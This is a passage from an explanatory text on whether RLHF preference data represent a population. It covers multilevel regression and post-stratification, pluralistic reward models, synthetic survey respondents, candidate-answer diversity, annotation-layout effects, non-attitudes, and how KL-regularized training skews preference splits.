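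2. A multilevel regression estimates how each characteristic affects the chance that someone prefers the needs-first answer. The effects of the different age bands, for example, shrink towards a common average, and bands with few annotators shrink the most.
3. The regression predicts the needs-first share in every cell, including cells with no annotators.
4. The developer post-stratifies the predictions by averaging them over the cells of interest, with each cell counted in proportion to its population.

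The regression works in log-odds, the same scale as the gap between two reward scores. Suppose the baseline is 0.41, which corresponds to 60%. Being a woman adds 0.10, being over 70 subtracts 0.50, belonging to a certain religion subtracts 0.40, and having a degree adds 0.20 while not having one subtracts 0.10. For women over 70 of that religion, the total is −0.19 with a degree and −0.49 without, or predicted shares of 45% and 38%. If the country has 20,000 such women with degrees and 80,000 without, the estimate for the whole group is

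(20,000 × 0.45 + 80,000 × 0.38) / 100,000 ≈ 0.39

The developer gets this figure even if none of the annotators is a woman over 70 of that religion. The estimate is based on the answers of other women, other people over 70 and other members of the religion, and it assumes that the effects of sex, age and religion can be added together. If old age changes women's views in this religion but not men's, the regression will not capture the difference unless the developer includes a term for that combination and has enough annotators to estimate it.

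### An election forecast from Xbox players

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known test of MRP on a badly skewed sample. It used an opt-in poll on Microsoft's Xbox, which collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people over the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. Although Mitt Romney lost the election, the raw answers pointed to a landslide in his favor.

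The researchers divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which left only about two respondents per cell on average. One regression predicted whether someone supported either major candidate, and a second predicted whether a major-party supporter chose Barack Obama. Both also used Obama's 2008 vote share in the respondent's state. The researchers took the cell sizes from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters.

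On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 points from the result. The average error across the 50 states and Washington, DC was 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues also compared their estimates for demographic groups with the 2012 exit poll. The median difference was 1.5 points for groups defined by one characteristic and 2.4 points for groups defined by two. For women aged 65 and over, a rare group on Xbox, they estimated 49.5% support for Obama, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. The largest differences were for small groups such as liberal Republicans, for which the exit poll is also unreliable.

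The sample's size helped, since 7% of it was still more than 20,000 women. But size can't be the main reason, because the *Literary Digest*, a magazine, had more than two million responses in 1936 and wrongly predicted a landslide. The Xbox researchers also knew each respondent's party, ideology and previous vote, which together strongly predict how someone will vote. Once the regression includes them, selection only has to be ignorable among people with the same politics. For example, a Republican on Xbox who voted for John McCain in 2008 has to vote like similar Republicans who don't play games. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) later used party affiliation to show that much of the movement in the polls came from changes in which party's supporters responded, rather than from people changing their minds.

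Preference data have no obvious equivalent of the previous vote. If a developer asked annotators a question about family duty from a good national survey, the answers would predict responses to the care-home question much better than age or sex would. But they would help little with prompts about immigration or religious jokes.

### Reward models that share information

An ordinary reward model treats all annotators as one group. In terms of the Fay–Herriot formula, it puts no weight on a minority's deviation from everyone else. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group, but most groups would have too few comparisons. Some researchers have tried approaches between these two.

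Chen and Rege (2024), in *PAL*, assume that people's preferences are mixtures of a few shared patterns, called prototypes. The training procedure learns the prototypes from everyone's comparisons and gives each user a set of weights on them. In a simplified version for the care-home question, one prototype might favour the needs-first answer by a score gap of 2 and another might favour the duty-first answer by the same amount. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 then has a gap of

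0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1

and a 73% chance of choosing needs-first. With two prototypes, a new user's position is a single number, so a few comparisons may be enough to estimate it. This is why Chen and Rege can extend the model to users who weren't in the training data. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which includes PAL among its comparisons, instead gives the reward model a written persona for each user.

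PAL borrows strength much as small-area estimation does, but its output isn't a small-area estimate. Training finds the weights that best fit each user's choices but attaches no margin of error to them, so weights based on three comparisons look as definite as weights based on three hundred. PAL also doesn't estimate how common each mixture is in a population, which would require census figures, as in step 4 of MRP. If no prototype matches the minority's view, the model will represent people in that minority as mixtures of other people's opinions.

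Wu and Bodhwani warn that a learned pattern may predict choices well without corresponding to any stable value or social group. They suggest checking whether the same patterns reappear when researchers resample the data. A developer could get a rough margin of error for a group's figure by resampling the annotators, retraining the model each time and recording how much the figure changed. This margin would account only for chance variation, not for annotators missing from the original data.

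### How well demographics predict a judgment

Other models use demographic descriptions to predict what a person will say, which would be useful for groups with few annotators. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such information helps, using 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. The model had a separate component for each annotator and shared components for annotators of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, the researchers also assigned annotators to groups at random.

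The demographic components made no statistically significant difference for any group, and random groups did just as well. For women's judgments, the average F1 score was 62.2 without group components, 62.3 with gender components and 62.4 with random groups. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each member. However, this was a hard test of whether demographics help, because the model already had an average of about 22 judgments from each annotator.

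*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model could predict individual people's judgments, including those of people absent from its training data. It combined five datasets, with 147,297 judgments by 2,614 American annotators on qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, and trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, with the kind of output layer used in reward models. For annotators in the training data, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved predictions, but giving it an identification number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference.

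The model's predictions improved for annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, because the combination identified them and the model could learn their individual habits. Predictions improved little or not at all for annotators with common combinations.

These results count against predicting an individual's judgments from a demographic profile, but they don't rule out estimating group averages. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, and 62% of the women and 58% of the men prefer the needs-first answer. The best guess for every person is needs-first, which is right 60% of the time whether or not the model knows the person's sex, even though the two group averages differ by 4 points. An F1 score mostly measures the accuracy of individual guesses, while MRP needs only accurate estimates of the group averages.

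Still, if demographics explain little of why people disagree, MRP based only on demographics has the same weakness as demographic weights. The evidence is also limited, because neither study included religion and rating a comment's politeness is a different task from advising someone about a parent. The 2025 paper also cites work by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics did improve predictions of individual ratings. The most consistent lesson is that a developer can learn more from a few of a person's own judgments than from four demographic facts about them.

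### Synthetic respondents

Some researchers go further and ask a language model to answer as if it were a particular kind of person, such as a retired Catholic woman in Ohio. This costs very little and avoids the problem of people declining to be interviewed. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to adopt the characteristics of real people and rate their feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study. But the synthetic answers varied less than the real ones, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings often differed from those in the survey. Small changes in the wording of the prompt also changed the answers.

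Later work has mostly found the same pattern. *Necessary for What?*, a November 2026 study of what information synthetic respondents receive, summarizes the evaluations as showing that models can come close to overall opinion while misrepresenting how opinions vary and how groups differ. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large survey of Americans' policy opinions and again found that the models were weak on subgroups and severely sensitive to wording. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that simulated people are most accurate on questions where people largely agree and for respondents with common patterns of answers. They are less accurate for unusual respondents, and they almost completely fail to reproduce the clusters found among real respondents.

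Models can make large errors when estimating the views of small groups. Verasight (2025) gave models the demographic and political traits of real respondents and asked them to predict those people's answers. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes an average error of about 8 points for core demographic groups, with errors of up to 15 points for groups such as Black respondents and 30 for Pacific Islanders. A random sample of 25 people per group would also give an average error of about 8 points. Some of the 30-point error may come from the survey itself, because a national sample contains very few Pacific Islanders. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

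Newer language models simulate survey respondents better than older ones, but the best have only matched a simple statistical method. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 language models on a Lithuanian workplace survey and scored how well their answers reproduced features such as the spread of responses and the correlations between questions. The best model scored 0.81. A copula, a statistical model that imitates the distributions and correlations in other respondents' data, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. In a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026), newer models did better than their predecessors, and the best matched the copula. However, the copula needs data from real respondents, which a developer does not have for an unsurveyed group.

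The choice of information in the description also matters. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier work in which predictions became much worse when the model received only age, gender, race and political ideology. In *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), Wang, Khoo and Wang use no demographic descriptions. They generate many simulated people with varied attitudes and weight them so that their combined answers match a real survey's published totals. On unseen questions from 14 American surveys, the average squared error was 0.014, or a typical miss of about 12 points. This approach can adjust to a population's overall answers only when real totals for that population are available.

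### Predictions for groups with no data

If no annotator belongs to a group, the developer has to assume something about its views. Training an ordinary reward model amounts to assuming that the group's members think like everyone else in the data. For the religious minority, this gives an estimate of 61% support for the needs-first answer, when the true figure is 11%. A prediction based on similar religious communities could be off by 20 points and still be much more accurate. *ExpertIVS* (2026), which simulates people's values with language models, finds that demographics can guide plausible guesses when there is no direct evidence of someone's values.

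Predictions can also help a developer decide whom to recruit. If a language model predicts that a group will strongly favour the duty-first answer, surveying 50 of its members is probably a better use of money than surveying 50 more people from the majority. *Plausible but Not Valid* accepts language models for pilot studies that look for the direction of an effect, but rejects them as replacements for a human sample.

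Even a prediction for a group with no respondents can be a proper small-area estimate. For such a group, the Fay–Herriot formula puts all the weight on the prediction, which has a typical error of at least 8 points in the regional example. The developer knows that error because other regions have both predictions and real answers. MRP provides a margin of error for empty cells in a similar way. A language model that answers "as" a member of the minority usually gives a figure without a margin of error. Asking it a thousand times shows how much its answers vary, but not how far they are from the minority's views.

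A developer could produce the missing error estimate by making the same kind of prediction for groups that have real respondents and comparing the predictions with their answers. The language model's figure could then replace the regression's prediction or become one of its inputs, with real answers correcting it wherever they exist. Several papers from November 2026 suggest a similar approach. The title of one preregistered comparison, *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), makes the same distinction between using synthetic answers as estimates and using them as inputs to a statistical model. Partial pooling is another name for shrinkage across groups. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) argues for combining AI predictions with surveys, and *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026)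 reviews the methods. Datasets of real group opinions, such as SubPOP and PLURAL, could provide the answers needed to measure the error.

A language model's measured error may understate its error for the groups that most need a prediction. Researchers can measure error only for groups that answer surveys, and those groups probably also write more of the text that models learn from. A model that misses by 8 points on groups with plenty of data may well miss by more on a community that rarely appears in surveys or training text. Ten real answers from that community can't establish its views, but if nine of them contradict the prediction, the developer has a reason to ask more people.

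## What people are asked, and whether their answers are opinions

A developer could recruit 1,000 adults who match the country on every characteristic that affects opinions, have all of them take part, and still collect data that misrepresents the country. Each record also depends on the prompt, the candidate answers, the screen layout, and whether the annotator had an opinion at all. Survey researchers call this kind of problem measurement error, and weighting can't correct it because everyone in the sample faced the same flawed task.

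### The choice of prompts

A developer must sample prompts as well as people, and the mix of prompts affects how much people seem to disagree. Suppose younger and older annotators differ by 40 points on prompts about family duty and by 2 points on everything else. The average gap is about 4 points if 5% of the prompts concern family duty, and 21 points if half of them do.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this effect. Researchers at Meta asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday prompts. They described the answers with two scales that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and individual autonomy. The second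 runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise diversity and taking part in decisions.

In the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects like God, abortion and national pride, these scales account for much of the difference between countries. They accounted for very little of that difference when the prompts were more like "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", although people within each country still differed widely. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries looked similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political. A developer who tested only such prompts might wrongly conclude that one chatbot would suit all five countries equally well on any subject.

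### Candidate answers with the same values

The survey's main purpose was to compare people's preferences with the answers that models write. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched national figures for age, gender, education and region, and for race in the United States. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers selected three of the answers by hand, one from each end of a value scale and one that was balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model.

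About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel scales. For these prompts, a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. Each person's position on a scale was the average score of the answers they chose. In every country, positions clustered around the middle but spread widely in both directions.

Next, 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (both since superseded), answered the same prompts in their own words. GPT-4o also judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. On the hand-picked answers, it agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two scales. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

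Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched the preference scores of only 41% of people. They counted a person as matched if the person scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two scales. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model.

The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, so it doesn't follow that 59% of people disliked the models' answers. People picked the default answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Many people evidently liked a typical model answer best, perhaps because it was clearer or more useful. When the researchers put these choices back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, because the default answer usually fell at that end of the scale, but many people still preferred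 survival-oriented answers.

The lack of variety matters more for preference data, because annotators can choose only from the candidates they see. Developers commonly generate candidates by sampling a model several times at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more random. According to the paper's text, 60% to 80% of the sets of four answers sampled this way had no traditional answer, or no survival-oriented one. The averages in one of its figure captions imply slightly worse results, with no traditional answer in 85% of sets and no survival-oriented one in 70%. A higher temperature didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

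A developer could generate more candidates, but this is inefficient. If each answer independently has probability p of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of four is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

This equals 15% when p is about 4%. To raise the chance to 60%, the developer would need 23 answers per prompt, far more than an annotator could sensibly compare.

### Making the candidates differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They ask one model to write all four candidates together, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", so that it can take its first answer into account when writing the second. With this method, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer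 from 30% to 53%.

They used prompts from PRISM to test whether this affects training. Each prompt had three sets of candidates: four ordinary samples from Llama, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and four negatively correlated answers from Llama. A GPT-4o judge replaced the annotators. To create a dataset of traditional preferences, for example, it picked the most traditional candidate for every prompt. The researchers trained two Llama models on each dataset with several methods, and the same judge compared their answers with those of the untrained models.

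The table gives the results for the larger model with DPO. A figure of 50% means training had no effect on the value in question.

| Value the judge preferred | Ordinary samples, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

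Negatively correlated candidates gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt.

Using a judge that always tried to choose the most traditional answer, instead of people, makes this a useful test of the candidates. When the candidates were ordinary, the model still barely learned traditional values, and a better sample of people wouldn't have solved that problem. Secular-rational preferences were also hard to learn from ordinary candidates, because nearly all of them were already secular-rational and choosing between them gave the model little information.

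The test provides weaker evidence that negatively correlated sampling would capture real people's preferences. It covers two broad scales, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge don't describe all human values. On 120 hand-labelled pairs of answers, the judge was right 86% of the time on the first scale and 78% on the second. One model, Llama, writes all the candidates, so a "traditional" answer is Llama's version of one. If a duty-first answer to the care-home question sounds preachy, people who believe in family duty may reject it, and the data will understate support for their view.

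### What Community Alignment contains

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. A data-labelling company hired the 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and they are separate from the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidate responses, so researchers can measure how much they disagree, which they cannot do with PRISM.

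In the first round of each conversation, the annotator chose from three negatively correlated answers and a default one. In later rounds, the annotator wrote the prompts, and all four answers were negatively correlated.

The annotators still don't represent the five countries. The researchers selected 2,215 of them to match targets for age, gender and ethnicity, to within 5 percentage points in most cases, but they couldn't match education. About three-quarters of the American annotators in this group had completed post-secondary education. Every annotator also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the explanations.

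The prompts also leave out some subjects. The researchers used Llama to generate the preset prompts and told it to avoid politics and physical or emotional health, among other subjects. A question about a sick father might well be excluded. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions suggested family, religion and politics as topics. But the dataset measures disagreement best on prompts that many people judged, and the ban applied to the preset prompts, which the researchers created for that purpose.

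### Five versions of one task

The layout of a task can change the results even when the people, prompts and options stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators from Prolific to five versions of one task. Everyone read the same definitions and judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet.

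| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

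The 7.4-point difference in offensive-language labels is nearly as large as the 8-point error caused by the shortage of carers on the care-home panel. Random assignment made the annotators comparable across versions, so there is no demographic imbalance for weights to correct. The single-screen version produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two versions, annotators used each label less often when its question came second, possibly because they were tired.

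The differences carried over to models trained on the labels. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen data agreed less with the other four models than those four agreed with one another. It also had the lowest accuracy on a test set that combined labels from all five versions, although the gap was only 2 or 3 points.

Survey researchers have found similar effects for decades. As Kern and colleagues recount, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts, which is a concern for preference data. A developer can randomise which candidate response appears first, so that neither benefits on average from its position. But there may be no neutral wording or layout, in which case a developer can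 only try several and report how much the results change.

### Answers without a settled opinion

Sometimes an annotator has no opinion to report, however the question is worded. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on how to combine annotators' answers without first checking whether the answers are preferences. It draws on sixty years of behavioural research to describe three problems.

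Some people who have no opinion on a survey question answer it anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. These answers are called non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their own answers in an earlier interview. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

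Non-attitudes can make the public look more evenly divided than it is. Suppose that 45% of adults prefer the needs-first answer to the care-home question, 25% prefer the duty-first answer, and 30% have no view and click at random. Half of the 30% land on each side, so the data show a 60/40 split, but the split among people with a view is 64/36. A reward model trained on these data learns a score gap of 0.41 between the answers, whereas it would learn a gap of 0.59 if only people with a view had answered.

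Asking the same people again would reveal the problem. If the 30% without a view click at random each time and everyone else repeats their answer, half of that 30%, or 15% of all annotators, will switch. The developer can double the share who switch to estimate how many have no view. This assumes that people don't remember their first answer, and that nobody with an opinion misclicks or changes their mind.

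The second problem is constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. In the care-home case, an annotator might favour duty when the user writes "my dad, who raised me alone" and the user's needs when the user writes "an elderly relative". Researchers can detect this by asking equivalent questions in different words.

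Constructed preferences can still be useful. If someone chooses the duty-first answer in 75% of wordings, a developer could reasonably treat this as a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree. But a reward model may learn to respond to the wording instead of that preference.

The third problem is that people may interpret the criterion differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. They could then disagree about which answer is more helpful even if they wanted the same things from a chatbot. Asking each annotator again won't reveal this, because each applies their own meaning consistently. If the interpretations differ between groups, researchers may mistake this for a difference in values. They can look for such group differences with differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether people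 from different groups who answer related questions alike still answer this one differently. They can also interview annotators about how they interpreted the criterion.

Personalised answers might suit people who disagree because their values differ, but if people disagree only because they interpret "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the question they were asked.

### Evidence of inconsistent ratings

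Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated a model's answer to a prompt more than once, with the model, prompt and answer all identical. They found 44 pairs of ratings that differed by at least 15 points on PRISM's 100-point scale. One participant said "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

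The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to confusion or carelessness, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled opinion. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole, because the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings. The classifications also depend on the researchers' judgement. They classified every case involving a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude, on the grounds that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such an exchange. But PRISM participants rated opening replies from up to four models together, so in some cases the same greeting might have received a lower score because it appeared beside better ones.

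They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

The requests in another pair were less clearly equivalent. Both were about finding weaknesses in an app, but one specified "without exploiting them" and the other asked for detailed steps. Someone who rated the second as more harmful may have been responding to this difference in wording. With only three pairs, such judgements considerably affect the overall figure.

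### Separating the causes of disagreement

The same amount of disagreement can have different causes. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) found that some annotators apply emotion labels more broadly than others, and that annotators draw the boundaries between particular emotions in different places. Skipped items can also look like disagreement. In preference data, mistakes may account for only a minority of disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2025), cited in Xu, Santosh and Plank's *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, found disagreement on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error.

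The statistical framework by Chew and colleagues can separate the causes. In the version where each person can have their own true answer, a recorded answer depends on four things besides the view people share. The table applies these four to an annotator who picks the duty-first answer.

| Source | Possible reason for her choice | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | She believes children owe their parents care | She chooses similar answers to other family prompts |
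| Difficulty of the item | Both answers are muddled | Most annotators waver on this pair |
| Lasting habit | She always picks the more formal answer | She does the same on prompts about cooking |
| Passing circumstances | She was tired | She changes her choice the next day |

A developer can't distinguish between these explanations from a single choice. They need several people to judge each item, the same people to judge many items, and some of those people to judge the same item more than once.

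The sentence-pair dataset that Chew and colleagues used has most of these features. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and explained their labels. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

The apparent cause of error depended on the definition of error. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were nine times higher for ambiguous items. Part of this link is built in, because they had used the annotations to identify the ambiguous items. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, nearly all the variation was between annotators. Annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. They seem to have had a definite reading of those sentences and kept to it, even when others disagreed.

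The researchers then examined who approved whose labels. If there is one shared truth, approval should depend mainly on the item. If people have different but stable interpretations, certain pairs of annotators should consistently approve or reject each other's labels. The estimated variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for the strictness of the reviewer and 0.23 for particular pairs of annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better. A mixture of shared and individual truths seems a safer reading, since the variance for items was about four times that for pairs and there were only four annotators. The researchers also warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training, rather than because they share a distinct point of view.

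### Dropping inconsistent annotators

An obvious remedy is to remove annotators whose answers are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing this in PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and raised average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

The 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so keeping only the more consistent half would raise the average by about half as much. The paper's appendix doesn't explain how the 18.6% follows from its simulation results. With five annotators per request, it reports 17 reversed verdicts when all five came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the other half.

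The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests, and it doesn't use repeated questions. Someone who rates every privacy request as very harmful and every financial one as harmless looks highly consistent, while someone who judges each request by its details, whatever the theme, can get about the same score as a person who clicks at random. Removing annotators who score as inconsistent could therefore remove some of the most careful ones.

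Filtering can also make a sample less representative. Suppose 65% of a country's adults have no degree, and 53% of them prefer the needs-first answer, compared with 73% of graduates, so the national share is 60%. A consistency check removes 40% of the annotators without degrees and 20% of the graduates. People without degrees then fall to 58% of the sample, and the needs-first share rises to 61.4%. Weighting by education would correct this if the annotators who failed the check had the same opinions as similar people who passed.

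Ghafouri and colleagues found little sign of such a pattern in PluriHarms, where age, education, income, race and politics explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. But their model included only 97 annotators, so it could have missed small differences.

Inconsistency is a more serious problem when it is related to people's opinions. In PluriHarms, the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65, so filtering out inconsistent people mostly removed those who saw less harm.

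In the care-home case, suppose the check removes 40% of duty-first annotators and 20% of needs-first ones in every demographic group. The needs-first share rises from 60% to 67%, and weighting can't correct this. This could easily happen if the candidate answers lack variety. When both answers to a prompt start from the user's needs, annotators who believe in family duty have little reason to prefer either one and may choose differently each time. A developer who removed them as unreliable would also lose their choices on prompts that did offer a duty-first answer.

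Repeated questions are still useful for measuring how much of a dataset is unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, and estimate that judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so that rate would give only three to five repeats. That is too few to decide whether to remove someone, but the 3,603 annotators together would provide thousands of repeats, enough to estimate well how often people change their answers on each kind of prompt.

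Developers could then attribute unstable answers to the prompt instead of removing the annotators who gave them. They could rewrite a prompt that everyone answers inconsistently, add a response that some annotators find missing, or offer a "no preference" option. If 30% of a representative sample chose that option on the care-home question, the developer would have evidence that many people in the country have no preference on it, which a forced choice would hide.

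## How many people's preferences become one reward

Suppose a developer has avoided every problem described so far. The annotators match the country's population, the candidate answers cover its range of views, and every recorded choice reflects a real opinion. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) formalises this ideal by calling a preference dataset representative if, for every pair of answers, the share of recorded choices favouring one equals the share of the population that would choose it. Standard training can still turn such data into a chatbot that reflects the population poorly. The training gives each answer a single score for everybody, and much of what affects that score has nothing to do with who the annotators are.

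### From a 60/40 split to a chatbot's answers

In the care-home case, the 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.405 between the scores of the needs-first and duty-first answers. The developer then trains the chatbot for a high average reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. This penalty is a number, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This problem has a known solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take as their starting point:

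trained probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With only two answers, it is simpler to work in odds. Since e^0.405 is 1.5,

trained odds of needs-first = reference odds × 1.5^(1/β)

The table shows how often the trained chatbot gives the needs-first answer.

| Needs-first share in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
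|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

Only one of the nine combinations reproduces the poll's 60%. A developer whose reference model starts at 10% could reach 60% by setting β to about 0.16, but the same β applies to every prompt, and the reference model's starting share varies from prompt to prompt. If the reference model starts at 90%, no value of β gives 60%, because training can only increase the share of the higher-scoring answer.

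As Xiao and colleagues point out, this bias remains even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, so better annotators can't remove it. When β is very small, the majority's answer displaces all others, however narrow the majority. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how a chatbot trained without a penalty switches from never giving an answer to always giving it when support for that answer rises from just under half to just over half. A sampling error of one percentage point, which would be minor in a poll, could therefore decide every reply on the subject.

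Real reference models seem to be far from even. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often made one answer vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces and so shrinks as the answer grows. But this evidence concerns individual answers. Thousands of differently worded answers can put duty first, and together they may be fairly probable even if each one is not. The formula also describes the result of training to completion, and a developer may stop earlier.

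Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The solution then no longer depends on the reference model, and the chatbot gives each answer with probability proportional to e^reward, which restores the 60/40 split. In its pure form, the method would also spread probability over countless nonsense answers. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest.

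With Llama-2-7B and a β of 1, one version of the method reduced the mismatch between the chatbot and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match. The average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes), and perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The method is also designed to match the chatbot to the reward model rather than to the public, so any faults in how the reward model combines people's choices carry over to the chatbot.

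### An unintended voting rule

With two answers, the reward model records how annotators' preferences split, but with three or more it has to combine several splits into one ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when choices depend on information the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the annotator is. It proves that if annotators compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and higher places earn more points.

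In a second country, the care-home poll offers three answers. A starts from needs, C starts from duty, and B covers both. Of the adults, 55% rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (needs-first) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (both) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C (duty-first) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

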